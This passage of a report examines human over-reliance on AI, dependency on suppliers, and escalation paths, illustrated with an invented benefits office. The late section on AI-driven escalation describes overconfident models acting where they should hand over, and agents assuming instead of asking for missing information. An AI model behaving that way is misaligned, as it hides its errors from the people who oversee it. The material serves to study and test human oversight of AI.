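Many suppliers offer explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that people can spot bad reasoning in them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, provide the best evidence for this. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gained little. They followed a wrong first diagnosis in 63 to 80% of cases, compared with 25 to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. But the step-by-step prompt also made the model more accurate. On cases where all versions of the model were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

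Explanations did more harm among people who knew less. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant gain. A study of skin disease in Nature Medicine tested lay people and primary care clinicians. For lay people, explanations from a language model raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and cut it by about 21% when it was wrong, the study's lead author says in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Clinicians resisted the wrong advice and did best with a prediction and no explanation, according to Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. That contradicts the radiologists' results, perhaps because the radiologists had an unfamiliar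 puzzle and a written argument they could test against the scan.

Citations can mislead specialists as well. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. When the physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomise which sources looked convincing, but the difference is very large.

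If the invented office's recommender starts citing page numbers in the applicant's documents, the office's audit should include wrong proposals that cite a real but irrelevant page. Otherwise the measured rate will be too low.

### Time, difficulty and the order of events

Time pressure may make errors larger without making them more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI at least two weeks later. Experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one about 7% of the time, with or without a time limit. Under the limit, however, they gave the AI's number more weight and their errors were larger. An office that only counts wrong approvals and refusals would miss this effect, so it should also record the size of errors in decisions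 about amounts.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people relied more on AI for harder tasks, even where it was less accurate. The sepsis model shows how overall results can hide weaker performance on difficult cases. Across 6,928 past patients, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the original clinicians' actions, but that advantage disappeared in two kinds of complex case. An office that knows only a tool's overall accuracy therefore doesn't know its accuracy on the files where caseworkers most want help.

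A tool that is usually right gives people little practice at spotting its errors. A caseworker in the invented office who handles fifteen files a day sees three wrong proposals every two days if the recommender is wrong 10% of the time, but only one every seven working days if it is wrong 1% of the time. In the experiment on rare targets, students searching for a letter T missed a larger share of them when there were few to find. A better tool may therefore raise the over-reliance rate and still reduce the number of errors that get through. For every 1,000 proposals, staff would accept 60 wrong ones at a 10% error rate and 60% over-reliance, but only 9 at a 1% error rate and 90% over-reliance.

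Staff seem less likely to over-rely on AI advice if they form their own judgement before seeing it. Zewe reports that people who saw an AI explanation before forming their own view deferred to it more. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of experiments on matching faces, also found that performance fell steeply when people saw wrong predictions before judging, but it describes the evidence for showing predictions afterwards, as a second opinion, as preliminary. Answering first is not a complete remedy, because every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues did so, and most still gave way to a wrong answer with a convincing source.

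For the invented office, this suggests starting with new caseworkers, complicated files, the busiest week of the month and any output that comes with reasons or citations.

### Why two similar caseworkers work differently

Some over-reliance has nothing to do with inattention. Huang and colleagues model a worker who is perfectly rational and lets errors through anyway. She chooses d, the probability that she hands a task to the AI, and s, the effort she puts into checking the result. The chance that the task ends well is:

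success = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_w is her own accuracy, p_a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the share of AI errors she detects with effort s. The last term covers errors she detects and corrects by redoing the task herself. Her payoff is the value she places on success, minus the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work.

For any amount of checking, this payoff changes linearly with d, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. That leaves three workflows: doing the task by hand, accepting the AI's output unchecked, and delegating with checks. When another workflow becomes slightly better for her, she switches to it completely.

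Suppose the invented office's hardest files take 40 minutes by hand. Caseworkers get 90% of them right and the recommender gets 70% right. For simplicity, every check takes ten minutes, although the model lets the worker choose how long to spend. Each caseworker would spend up to 210 minutes of effort to get a decision right rather than wrong.

| Workflow in the invented office | Right decisions | Average minutes | Payoff to the caseworker |
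|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 90% | 40 | 149.0 |
| Accept unchecked | 70% | 0 | 147.0 |
| Check, catching 26% of errors | 77% | 13 | 148.6 |
| Check, catching 28% of errors | 78% | 13 | 149.5 |
| Check, catching 90% of errors | 94% | 21 | 177.2 |

A caseworker who would catch 26% of errors does better by hand, so she ignores the tool, while a colleague who would catch 28% does better using it. The colleague takes a third of the time but gets 22% of decisions wrong, compared with 10% for the first caseworker. On a report of files closed per hour, the colleague would look like the better performer.

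The third caseworker, who catches 90% of the tool's errors, makes better decisions than anyone working by hand. In this example, the tool improves decisions only for caseworkers who catch at least 74% of its errors, but it is worth using for anyone who catches at least 27%. Caseworkers between those two figures save time but make more mistakes than they would by hand, and applicants bear the consequences.

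Improving the tool can make this worse. A caseworker who catches only 10% of errors works by hand when the recommender is right on 70% of hard files. If its accuracy rises to 72%, accepting every recommendation unchecked is worth 151.2 to her, compared with 149 for working by hand. She switches, and her share of right decisions falls from 90% to 72%.

This is a theory, and real caseworkers don't calculate payoffs. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with one clinician who read 38 cases, which isn't enough to confirm it. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of the cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone got every finding right in 36.8%. In the model, the switch depends on how much time checking takes and how good people are at it, and it becomes gradual if delegation has drawbacks of its own that grow as people delegate more. The model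 still gives the invented office a reason to check its records for whether the 2,600 applications a month in which nobody opened the documents come mostly from a few people who have switched completely.

### How reliance and skill drift

Staff change how they use a tool as they get used to it, so a first measurement goes out of date. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a hospital system through its first year with an AI tool that proposes radiation doses for cancer patients. Planning became 15% faster, and staff felt more confident. But after a few months, one specialist told the researchers "I approve too quickly" and described their intuition as "rusting". The study drew on interviews, workshops and observation with 42 people and did not measure how many errors got through. The hospital's usual measures had all improved, so they would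 not have prompted anyone to look for a problem.

Logs from AI agents show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%. Many had therefore moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may be a sensible way to supervise a programming agent, whose work the user can test, but it would be riskier for an agent that updates benefit records overnight, when nobody is there to interrupt it.

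Reliance can also fall. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice. The advice was always sound, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the series went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own view. The decline was smaller when the system sometimes gave no advice. An office that repeats its audit should therefore look for correct proposals that experienced staff have begun to ignore, as well as wrong ones that everyone accepts.

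Staff can lose skill even while the tool works well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 2 to 10 percentage points.

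The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so something else may have changed between them. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have found less. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less watchful when no software was prompting them, which would be easier to reverse.

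The invented office can check for the same effect by having caseworkers decide 400 files a year without the recommender. They got 92.5% right in the first audit. A sample of this size can reliably detect only a fall of about 4 points or more. The office should report results for long-serving staff separately from those for people who joined after the tool arrived, since newcomers may never have learned to do the work without it and have no earlier score for comparison.

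### When the tool disappears

Staff who check every proposal a tool makes may still depend on it, because they no longer have time to do the work without it. A workflow depends on a tool if the work could not continue without it, and the organisation may not control when the tool becomes unavailable.

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*, the company could not identify foreign users in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Both models were back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's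 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the shutdown, and few customers can have come to depend on it in that time. This limited the disruption, but it also makes the episode weak evidence of how organisations cope with losing a model. The episode does show that a supplier can withdraw a model overnight for reasons unrelated to its customers.

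Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so customers could fall back on one of those. US federal agencies had a harder problem. MeriTalk reports that President Trump ordered agencies to cut ties with Anthropic after the company refused to allow its systems to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary also designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. A fallback from the same supplier does not help when an agency must stop using that supplier, and the agency cannot plan its work around when a court might rule.

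The list of AI-fed decisions should therefore name the underlying model and its supplier for each output. The invented office may find that its recommender, letter drafter and chatbot, bought from three companies, all run on the same model. Executives quoted by TechTarget recommend keeping an alternative model ready. That keeps the work moving, but the alternative will make different mistakes. Caseworkers who have learned where the old model goes wrong will look in the wrong places, so the office would have to measure reliance again.

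Continuity planners use the term "maximum tolerable period of disruption" for how long an activity can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. The invented office can work this out for its recommender. Suppose 500 applications arrive each working day, and caseworkers have 100 hours a day to decide them. With the recommender, a file takes 12 minutes, so they just keep up. Without it, a file takes 20 minutes, so they decide 300 a day and the queue grows by 200. Applicants normally wait 4 working days, and the office has promised a decision within 10.

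Each working day without the tool adds 200 files to the queue, or 0.4 of a day's wait once the tool is back. The office can therefore tolerate an outage of (10 − 4) / 0.4 = 15 working days. It would have kept its promise through the 12 working days that Fable 5 was unavailable, with waits reaching nearly 9 days. But staff only just keep up even with the tool, so without overtime the queue would not shrink afterwards, and a second outage of more than three working days would break the promise.

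The estimate depends on caseworkers still being able to decide a file in 20 minutes without help, which only a trial can confirm. In a switch-off exercise, one team works without the tool for a day, on a date that staff know in advance, with urgent cases excluded. The tool still runs in the background, hidden from the team, so the office can compare its proposals with the team's decisions afterwards. A manager records how many files the team finishes, senior staff check a sample for accuracy, and someone notes each time a caseworker gets stuck or turns to another tool. Any use of other tools, such as chatbots on phones, helps show what staff would fall back on if the usual tool failed.

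If files took 26 minutes each on the day of the exercise, the whole office working at that speed would make about 230 decisions a day, and the tolerable outage would fall from 15 working days to 11. The June withdrawal would then have broken the promise. One day's result is rough because people speed up again with practice, so a second exercise a few weeks later is worth running.

For some tools, staff will be unable to start the exercise. Without the fraud scorer, the invented office's investigators would have no queue unless they could go back to the selection rules they used before. The office should find those rules and write them down while people who remember using them still work there.

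## Mapping and testing who escalates what to whom

A caseworker who notices that the recommender has misread a rent can correct the file in front of her, but the same mistake will keep appearing in other files until somebody with authority over the recommender hears about it. In the invented benefits office, the recommender is wrong on about 12,000 of the year's 120,000 applications, and the audit suggests caseworkers reject about 4,800 of those wrong proposals. The office's escalation paths determine whether anyone else learns about them.

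### What to record for each path

An escalation can start with the system, a worker or the affected person. The office should map these separately because each catches different errors. A system flags only the problems its designers thought of, and a worker raises only what she notices and is willing to mention. Applicants appeal refusals but hardly ever wrong approvals, and they cannot challenge a sorting step they don't know exists.

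This is how the invented office might record one path of each kind.

| | Fraud scorer flags an application | Caseworker doubts the recommender | Applicant appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score above the cut-off | Summary conflicts with a document | Refusal letter |
| Sender | The scorer, automatically | Caseworker | Applicant or an adviser |
| Receiver | Investigation team | Senior caseworker | Appeals officer |
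| Power to stop or reverse | Can hold the payment | Can change this decision | Can reverse this refusal |
| Time allowed | 20 working days | None set | One month to appeal, two to reply |
| Evidence passed on | The score, without reasons | A short note | Appeal letter and documents |
| Does the sender hear back? | No, nobody matches results to scores | Sometimes, in conversation | The applicant does, the caseworker does not |

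The row on power shows that every receiver can correct a single case, but none can suspend the recommender or reopen other cases with the same error. The office needs another escalation path, so that anyone who sees a mistake recur can report it to a named manager who can stop the tool, or to her deputy when she is away.

The evidence row matters almost as much. An appeals officer who gets the documents without the recommender's summary can see that a refusal was wrong, but will probably blame a careless caseworker. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a handbook on AI systems that write software, proposes that each layer of checking should expose the evidence the next one needs. This office would therefore attach the saved proposal to every appeal.

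People also need to know which part of the job is theirs. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the four responsibilities that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assign, which are risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code addresses companies that build large models, but the division also fits a benefits office, where the director oversees, the process owner owns the risk, risk staff support and monitor, and the auditor provides assurance. The code also requires developers to give these people staff, money and access to information. Similarly, an office that names someone to receive doubtful cases needs to take other work off her.

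### The written path and the real one

The first version of the table usually comes from the procedure manual, and the office then has to check it against records and interviews. Process mining can help because, as Young notes, it also measures how closely work conforms to an intended model. The analyst would search for cases that should have passed through a senior caseworker's account but did not.

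Suppose the manual in the invented office tells caseworkers to fill in a form whenever the summary conflicts with the documents, and the senior caseworker received 40 forms last year. That is fewer than one form for every hundred of the roughly 4,800 wrong proposals that caseworkers rejected. A manager who saw only the forms would think the recommender almost never made mistakes.

The next step is to interview staff to find out where the other cases went. Asking "Who did you last ask about a file that looked wrong, and what happened next?" works better than asking whether they know the procedure. Most caseworkers might say that they fixed the file themselves. Several might name the same experienced colleague, who has no formal role but answers a dozen questions a day. She is part of the escalation path, and often a good part, because she answers within a minute. But she keeps no record, cannot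 change the recommender and is away for three weeks in August. The map should show her, and the office might sensibly give her the formal job of receiving escalations and time to do it.

### The Alibaba experiment

The most detailed recent evidence on how escalations work comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace, with 647 remote customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of the month, everyone worked as usual. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly assigned workers supervised an AI agent that handled some of their chats, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves.

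The agent took only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. It questioned the customer, identified the problem and applied the company's set procedure. Two algorithms monitored each conversation, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could handle. If either found a problem, the system handed the chat to the supervising worker, who then had to finish it. Workers could also watch the chats and take over at any moment.

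Workers with the AI agent had chats that were about 3% shorter overall, and neither customer ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly. The chats suitable for AI became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for the remaining chats, which workers still handled alone, rose by 0.09 points. Workers switched away from those chats less often, probably because the agent had reduced their workload.

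Wang and colleagues then sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how the escalation began and matched each one with a similar chat that a worker handled without the agent.

| How the chat escalated | Chats | Length compared with a human-only chat | Customers who came back about the same problem within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, because the request was beyond the agent | 4,879 | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
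| Algorithm, because the customer was frustrated | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.86 |

(The lengths here convert the paper's logarithmic coefficients into percentages. Wang and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, which makes the last saving look like 65%.)

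Workers rescued the technical chats, in which the agent had met a request it could not handle, but did much worse in chats where the algorithm had detected frustration. After taking over, they sent about nine messages in the frustration chats and ten in the technical ones. A language model that rated the transcripts classed them as proactive in 44% of the frustration chats and 58% of the technical ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a conversation looks beyond saving. The frustration alerts also tended to come late in the chat, while workers who stepped in unprompted did so earlier, when customers were only moderately annoyed.

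The experiment randomised who got the AI agent, but not how chats escalated. The algorithm picked out chats in which the customer was already unhappy, while the matched human chats only had to start out similar, and some of those went well. Part of the 0.93-point drop therefore probably reflects this selection, and the case for stepping in early is plausible but unproven. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, so the figure for unprompted takeovers rests on 418 ratings.

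The last row covers the 35% of the agent's chats that neither the algorithms nor the supervisors escalated. Customers rated these chats almost as badly as the frustrated ones. Since these customers did not return more often, Wang and colleagues think the agent solved their problems but in a way they disliked. An escalation system based on visible frustration would miss them.

Workers started only 19% of the escalations, and the algorithms started the rest. A company could raise that share by employing people who only supervise. These supervisors would probably step in sooner, but Wang and colleagues warn that they would lose touch with ordinary cases and spend their days with angry customers. The invented office faces the same choice with its public chatbot. Before choosing, it could record how far into each conversation the chatbot hands over, since staff can do much less with a handover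 after fifteen messages than with one after three.

### More flags than reviewers can handle

Every path ends with somebody who has limited time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases that need review in a period, L is the time each one takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewers' time. Suppose the invented office has stopped investigating the top 500 scores each month and now uses a fixed cut-off, with a more thorough investigation of six hours. The scorer flags 300 applications a month, or 3,600 a year, which would take 1,800 hours a month. Investigators have 1,500 hours. They can leave 50 cases a month unexamined or cut each investigation to five hours.

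People under pressure probably do some of both. Unexamined cases at least leave a backlog that a manager can count, but shorter checks leave no trace. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error and checks it closely only if the risk is above a threshold. Each minute of checking delays everything else in the queue, so the threshold rises as the queue grows. It falls if a missed error would do more harm. A draft that would be checked closely when the queue is short can therefore pass with only a glance when it is long. Naito cites evidence of the same effect among patent examiners. When a promotion reduces the hours they get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

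Hiring may help less than managers hope if the load keeps growing. In Naito's model, with load growing by 30% a year and capacity otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The model is uncalibrated and applies to places where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. The invented office can control the number of fraud flags by setting the cut-off, but it can't control the number of appeals, which applicants can now write with a chatbot in minutes.

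Hospitals have dealt with too many flags for decades. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that doctors dismissed 90% of them, with a 95% interval of 85 to 95%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found an average of 79.8%, with single studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. In both cases, rates differed widely between hospitals, so an office can't use either figure to predict how its own staff will respond.

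This pattern is called alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to warnings after seeing too many useless ones. But a dismissed warning may have been wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that experts judged from 29.4% to 100% of dismissals appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one large teaching hospital dismissed 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" warnings, and that pharmacists who reviewed dismissals recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Nearly half of the warnings concerned one combination of blood thinners. Rewriting the rule behind those warnings would have improved safety more than another training course on taking warnings seriously.

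An organisation therefore needs to track more than the dismissal rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also tracking how many alerts each role receives, how many call for action, how quickly people respond, why they override alerts and what happens afterwards. I would add the share of correct alerts that staff act on, measured every few months. If this share keeps falling while the tool stays the same, staff are probably tired of the alerts.

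### Staff who notice and say nothing

Surveys of public employees suggest that a large minority do not feel able to speak up. The 2025 staff survey of England's National Health Service drew 766,285 responses, a rate of 49%, according to the NHS (2026) national briefing. Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* reports that 60.29% of staff feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them, but only 47.59% are confident that their organisation would address the concern. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, 28.9% did not say they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, a figure that includes people who gave a neutral answer.

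Those figures describe what people expect to happen. The British Civil Service also asked staff what did happen, though about bullying and harassment. In its 2025 People Survey, 72% of staff knew how to raise a concern under the official code of conduct, and 76% were confident it would be investigated properly. Yet only 41% of those who had been bullied or harassed in the past year reported it. Of those who reported it, 27% thought the organisation took appropriate action and 33% felt punished for reporting. These rates may not carry over to AI-assisted work, because a doubtful AI summary is much less painful to report than a bullying manager. Still, most people who had something to report did not report it, even though most staff said they trusted the system.

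Research on silence at work suggests why. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people often withhold concerns because they feel they have little power compared with others at work, according to NYU Stern's summary. *Effects of Hierarchical Unit Culture and Power Distance Orientation on Nurses' Silence* looks at another reason, the belief that speaking up is futile. Nurses are usually the first to see a patient getting worse, much as caseworkers in a benefits office are the first to see a summary that doesn't match the documents.

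How an organisation responds to one concern seems to affect whether staff raise the next. In *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) synthesise 19 reports and link nurses' later choices about speaking up to how their organisation responded before. They also distinguish kinds of silence by motive, which is useful because the remedies differ. A caseworker who fears looking slow needs a manager who thanks people for raising doubts, one who thinks nobody will act needs to see something change, and one with forty files waiting needs a shorter reporting form.

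The table therefore has a row for whether the sender hears back. In the invented office, the senior caseworker could send a two-line reply to every report and a monthly note to everyone: "Eleven of you reported that the recommender reads weekly rents as monthly. The supplier fixed it on the 14th." This would take perhaps an hour a month.

### Receivers who cannot stop anything

A report can reach the right person and still have no effect. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where a reviewer can record a rejection but the action can still go ahead, from an effective gate, where the reviewer's decision changes what can happen next. An organisation can easily test which one it has by marking a test case "do not pay" in its records system and checking whether the payment run includes it.

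Formal authority can be weak in other ways. A senior caseworker may have the right to suspend the recommender but need the supplier to do it, and the supplier's contract may promise only a reply within five working days. An appeals officer may be able to overturn a refusal but know that each reversal counts against her department's performance figures. Alibaba's workers were better placed because a worker who took over a chat assumed full responsibility for it and needed nobody's permission.

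The simplest evidence that a receiver can stop or reverse a decision is a record of her doing so. The office can ask each receiver for the last three times she stopped or reversed something, and how long it took. If a receiver of 400 cases a year has never reversed one, either every case was sound or she has been approving things she could not change. An independent reviewer could usually tell which by checking twenty randomly chosen cases.

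### When the AI decides what to escalate

In the escalation paths described so far, staff could at least see the cases they failed to pass on. If a chatbot or agent decides when to call a person, no one sees the cases it should have escalated but didn't.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the decision in terms of two costs. The AI makes a prediction, then either acts on it, at a cost c_w if it is wrong, or escalates, at a labour cost c_l. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, escalating is cheaper when

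(1 − p) × c_w > c_l

Suppose a handover takes an employee in the invented office 20 minutes and correcting a wrong chatbot answer takes 200 minutes. The chatbot should then hand over whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. A chatbot that rates itself 95% sure on questions where it is right only 80% of the time will answer all of them, although it should hand over every one. *Act or Escalate?* found that overconfident models act on predictions they should hand over, and underconfident ones escalate work they could have done. This behaviour differs between models, so an office that switches to its fallback model during an outage also unintentionally changes its escalation policy.

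Confident mistakes also lower the escalation rate, which can look like an improvement. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a small model that passes difficult programming tasks to a larger one. As the share of confidently wrong answers rises, both accuracy and the escalation rate fall. A manager who sees the escalation rate drop from 12% to 8% may report that the chatbot has improved, when it may only have become more confident.

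AI agents that carry out longer tasks have a similar weakness. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and tests whether the agent notices. Leading products already let agents ask the user questions, but the agents rarely ask at the right time and tend to make a plausible assumption instead. The benchmark also penalises needless questions, since using an agent that asks fifty per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

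*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a triage agent that does better. It questions customers and routes them to the right team. In tests with synthetic scenarios, more than 90% of its handovers were necessary, and it made more than 90% of the necessary ones. The share of necessary handovers it makes may hold up in real use if the scenarios are realistic, but the share of its handovers that are necessary depends heavily on how many conversations need a person. Suppose half of the test scenarios did. Scoring 90% on both measures would then mean that the agent also handed over 10% of the scenarios that didn't need a person. At the same rates, a public chatbot where only 2% of conversations need a person would make 18 necessary handovers and 98 needless ones per 1,000 conversations. Only about 16% of handovers would be necessary, and staff would soon start to skim them.

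### Counting missed escalations

The same reasoning applies to every path. Let N be the number of cases, π the share that need attention, r the share of those that the path catches, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless cases that it escalates anyway. Then:

escalations = N(πr + (1 − π)f)

The office knows N and the number of escalations, but not π, r or f. Very different values of these three can produce the same number of escalations, so to estimate them the office has to examine cases that nobody escalated.

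In the invented office, the scorer flags 3,600 of 120,000 applications a year. Investigators examine 3,000 of these and find fraud in 1,250, or about 42%. The other 600 wait in the backlog until the office closes them unexamined. If investigators take cases in no particular order, the backlog should contain fraud at the same rate, or about 250 cases.

The remaining 116,400 applications have no flag. The office draws 500 of them at random, investigates them as thoroughly as the flagged ones, and finds 4 frauds. That is 0.8%, which implies about 930 frauds among all the unflagged applications. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 4 frauds. The exact 95% interval is about 0.2% to 2%, or about 250 to 2,400 missed frauds.

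| Where the fraud is | Estimated cases | Did anyone examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 1,250 | Yes |
| Flagged, but left in the backlog | 250 | No |
| Never flagged | 930 (250 to 2,400) | No |
| Total | 2,430 | About half |

About half of all fraud is therefore never examined, though the interval for the unflagged cases means the share could be anywhere from 29% to 68%. The unknown terms in the formula can now be estimated. The share of applications with fraud, π, is about 2%. The scorer catches r = 1,500 / 2,430, or 62%, of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags f = 2,100 / 117,570, or 1.8%, of legitimate ones. With these values, the formula gives the 3,600 flags that the office started with.

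None of this would have been visible from the number of flags alone. A much worse scorer that caught only 20% of fraud and wrongly flagged 2.65% of honest applicants would also have produced about 3,600 flags.

Hiring enough investigators to clear the backlog would uncover about 250 more frauds. Catching the 930 that the scorer misses would take a better scorer or another path, such as caseworkers' own suspicions. Lowering the cut-off could reduce the number of frauds found. If it raised r to 80% but also raised f to 4%, the scorer would flag about 6,650 applications, 29% of them fraudulent. Investigators who still took 3,000 of them in order of arrival would find about 880 frauds, down from 1,250. Taking the highest scores first avoids this loss, provided that applications with higher scores are more likely to be fraudulent.

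Investigating a sample of 500 files at six hours each takes 3,000 hours, or two months of the whole team's time, so the invented office hires temporary investigators. Sampling 2,000 files and finding 16 frauds would narrow the range to between about 530 and 1,500, but it would take four times as long. Sampling also subjects honest people to a check that nothing in their file justified. The office should pay them as normal while it investigates and should not refuse anyone merely for replying late.

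An organisation can check fewer items if it samples more heavily where defects are likely and reweights the results afterwards. In Jarmak's example of 1,000 items that include 20 defects, a random tenth would contain only about 2 of them, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The invented office could take half of its sample from applications scoring just below the cut-off. It must keep the other half random, because the scorer may give its lowest scores to the kinds of fraud it has never learned to recognise. Even if the 500 random files had contained no fraud, the office could still have been missing up to about 700 cases a year.

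### Testing the paths

Sampling unflagged cases reveals what an escalation path misses, but not the step at which a known problem gets lost, which planted cases can show. In the invented office, the 40 planted applications used to measure over-reliance can also test escalation if somebody follows each one to its end.

Suppose caseworkers reject 16 of the 40 wrong proposals, tell a senior caseworker about 5 of those, and the senior caseworker passes 2 to the manager who can have the recommender corrected. The largest loss is at the first step, where caseworkers miss 24 errors. At the second step, they don't report 11 of the 16 errors they caught, which is much easier to fix. The numbers are small, so the office should use them as a guide to where to ask questions. It should also tell the manager about the exercise, in case the planted errors lead her to suspend a working tool.

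An automated checker needs the same treatment. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap model that screens the work of AI agents and sends doubtful pieces to a more capable reviewer. The screener caught between 91.33% and 95.33% of the cases the researchers had deliberately corrupted. In that design, work that passes the screen goes ahead without further review, so the more capable reviewer never saw the remaining 5 to 9%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the screener would miss a larger share in real use.

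For the public chatbot, staff could write 100 questions, 50 that it can answer from the website and 50 that lack a vital fact or concern an emergency such as an eviction tomorrow. The first set measures f and the second measures r. The office should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. It should also include messages from polite, calm people in serious trouble, because a system that relies on signs of anger will miss them.

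Timed drills measure how long the office takes to stop a tool. At ten on a Monday morning, the auditor asks a caseworker to imagine that the recommender has started to misread every rent, and to report it as she normally would. The auditor then notes when each person learns of it. The drill ends when somebody with the authority to suspend the recommender says she would do so and shows that she knows how. The office handles 500 applications a day, so if the message waits two working days for a manager to return from leave, caseworkers will have decided about 1,000 more applications using the faulty summaries. The auditor should run a second drill while the person who usually receives these reports is away, and a third late on a Friday.

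Stopping the tool does not help the people it has already affected, so the drill should continue until someone has used the saved proposals to list the decisions made since the simulated fault began.

The office should also test the applicants' appeal route with people from outside the office. It could give ten volunteers a refusal letter from the letter drafter and ask them to find out how to appeal, by when, and what to send. Some should use a phone, and some should have limited English. If half of them give up or miss the deadline, a low number of appeals doesn't show that the refusals were right.

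## Tracing past failures from wrong output to institutional harm

Planted cases and drills show where warnings get lost in tests, but an organisation can also study past failures to see what happens when a real warning gets lost, sometimes for years. To trace a failure, an investigator asks what the system produced, which decision the output informed, how far people relied on it, who noticed the mistake, whom they told, what happened next and what harm resulted. Official inquiries are the best sources because they can obtain emails and minutes that people wrote before they knew the outcome.

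Three public bodies have left records full enough to trace from wrong output to institutional harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple division rather than AI. It is still worth tracing because officials can rely on arithmetic as heavily as on a language model, and because its Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents.

### Robodebt

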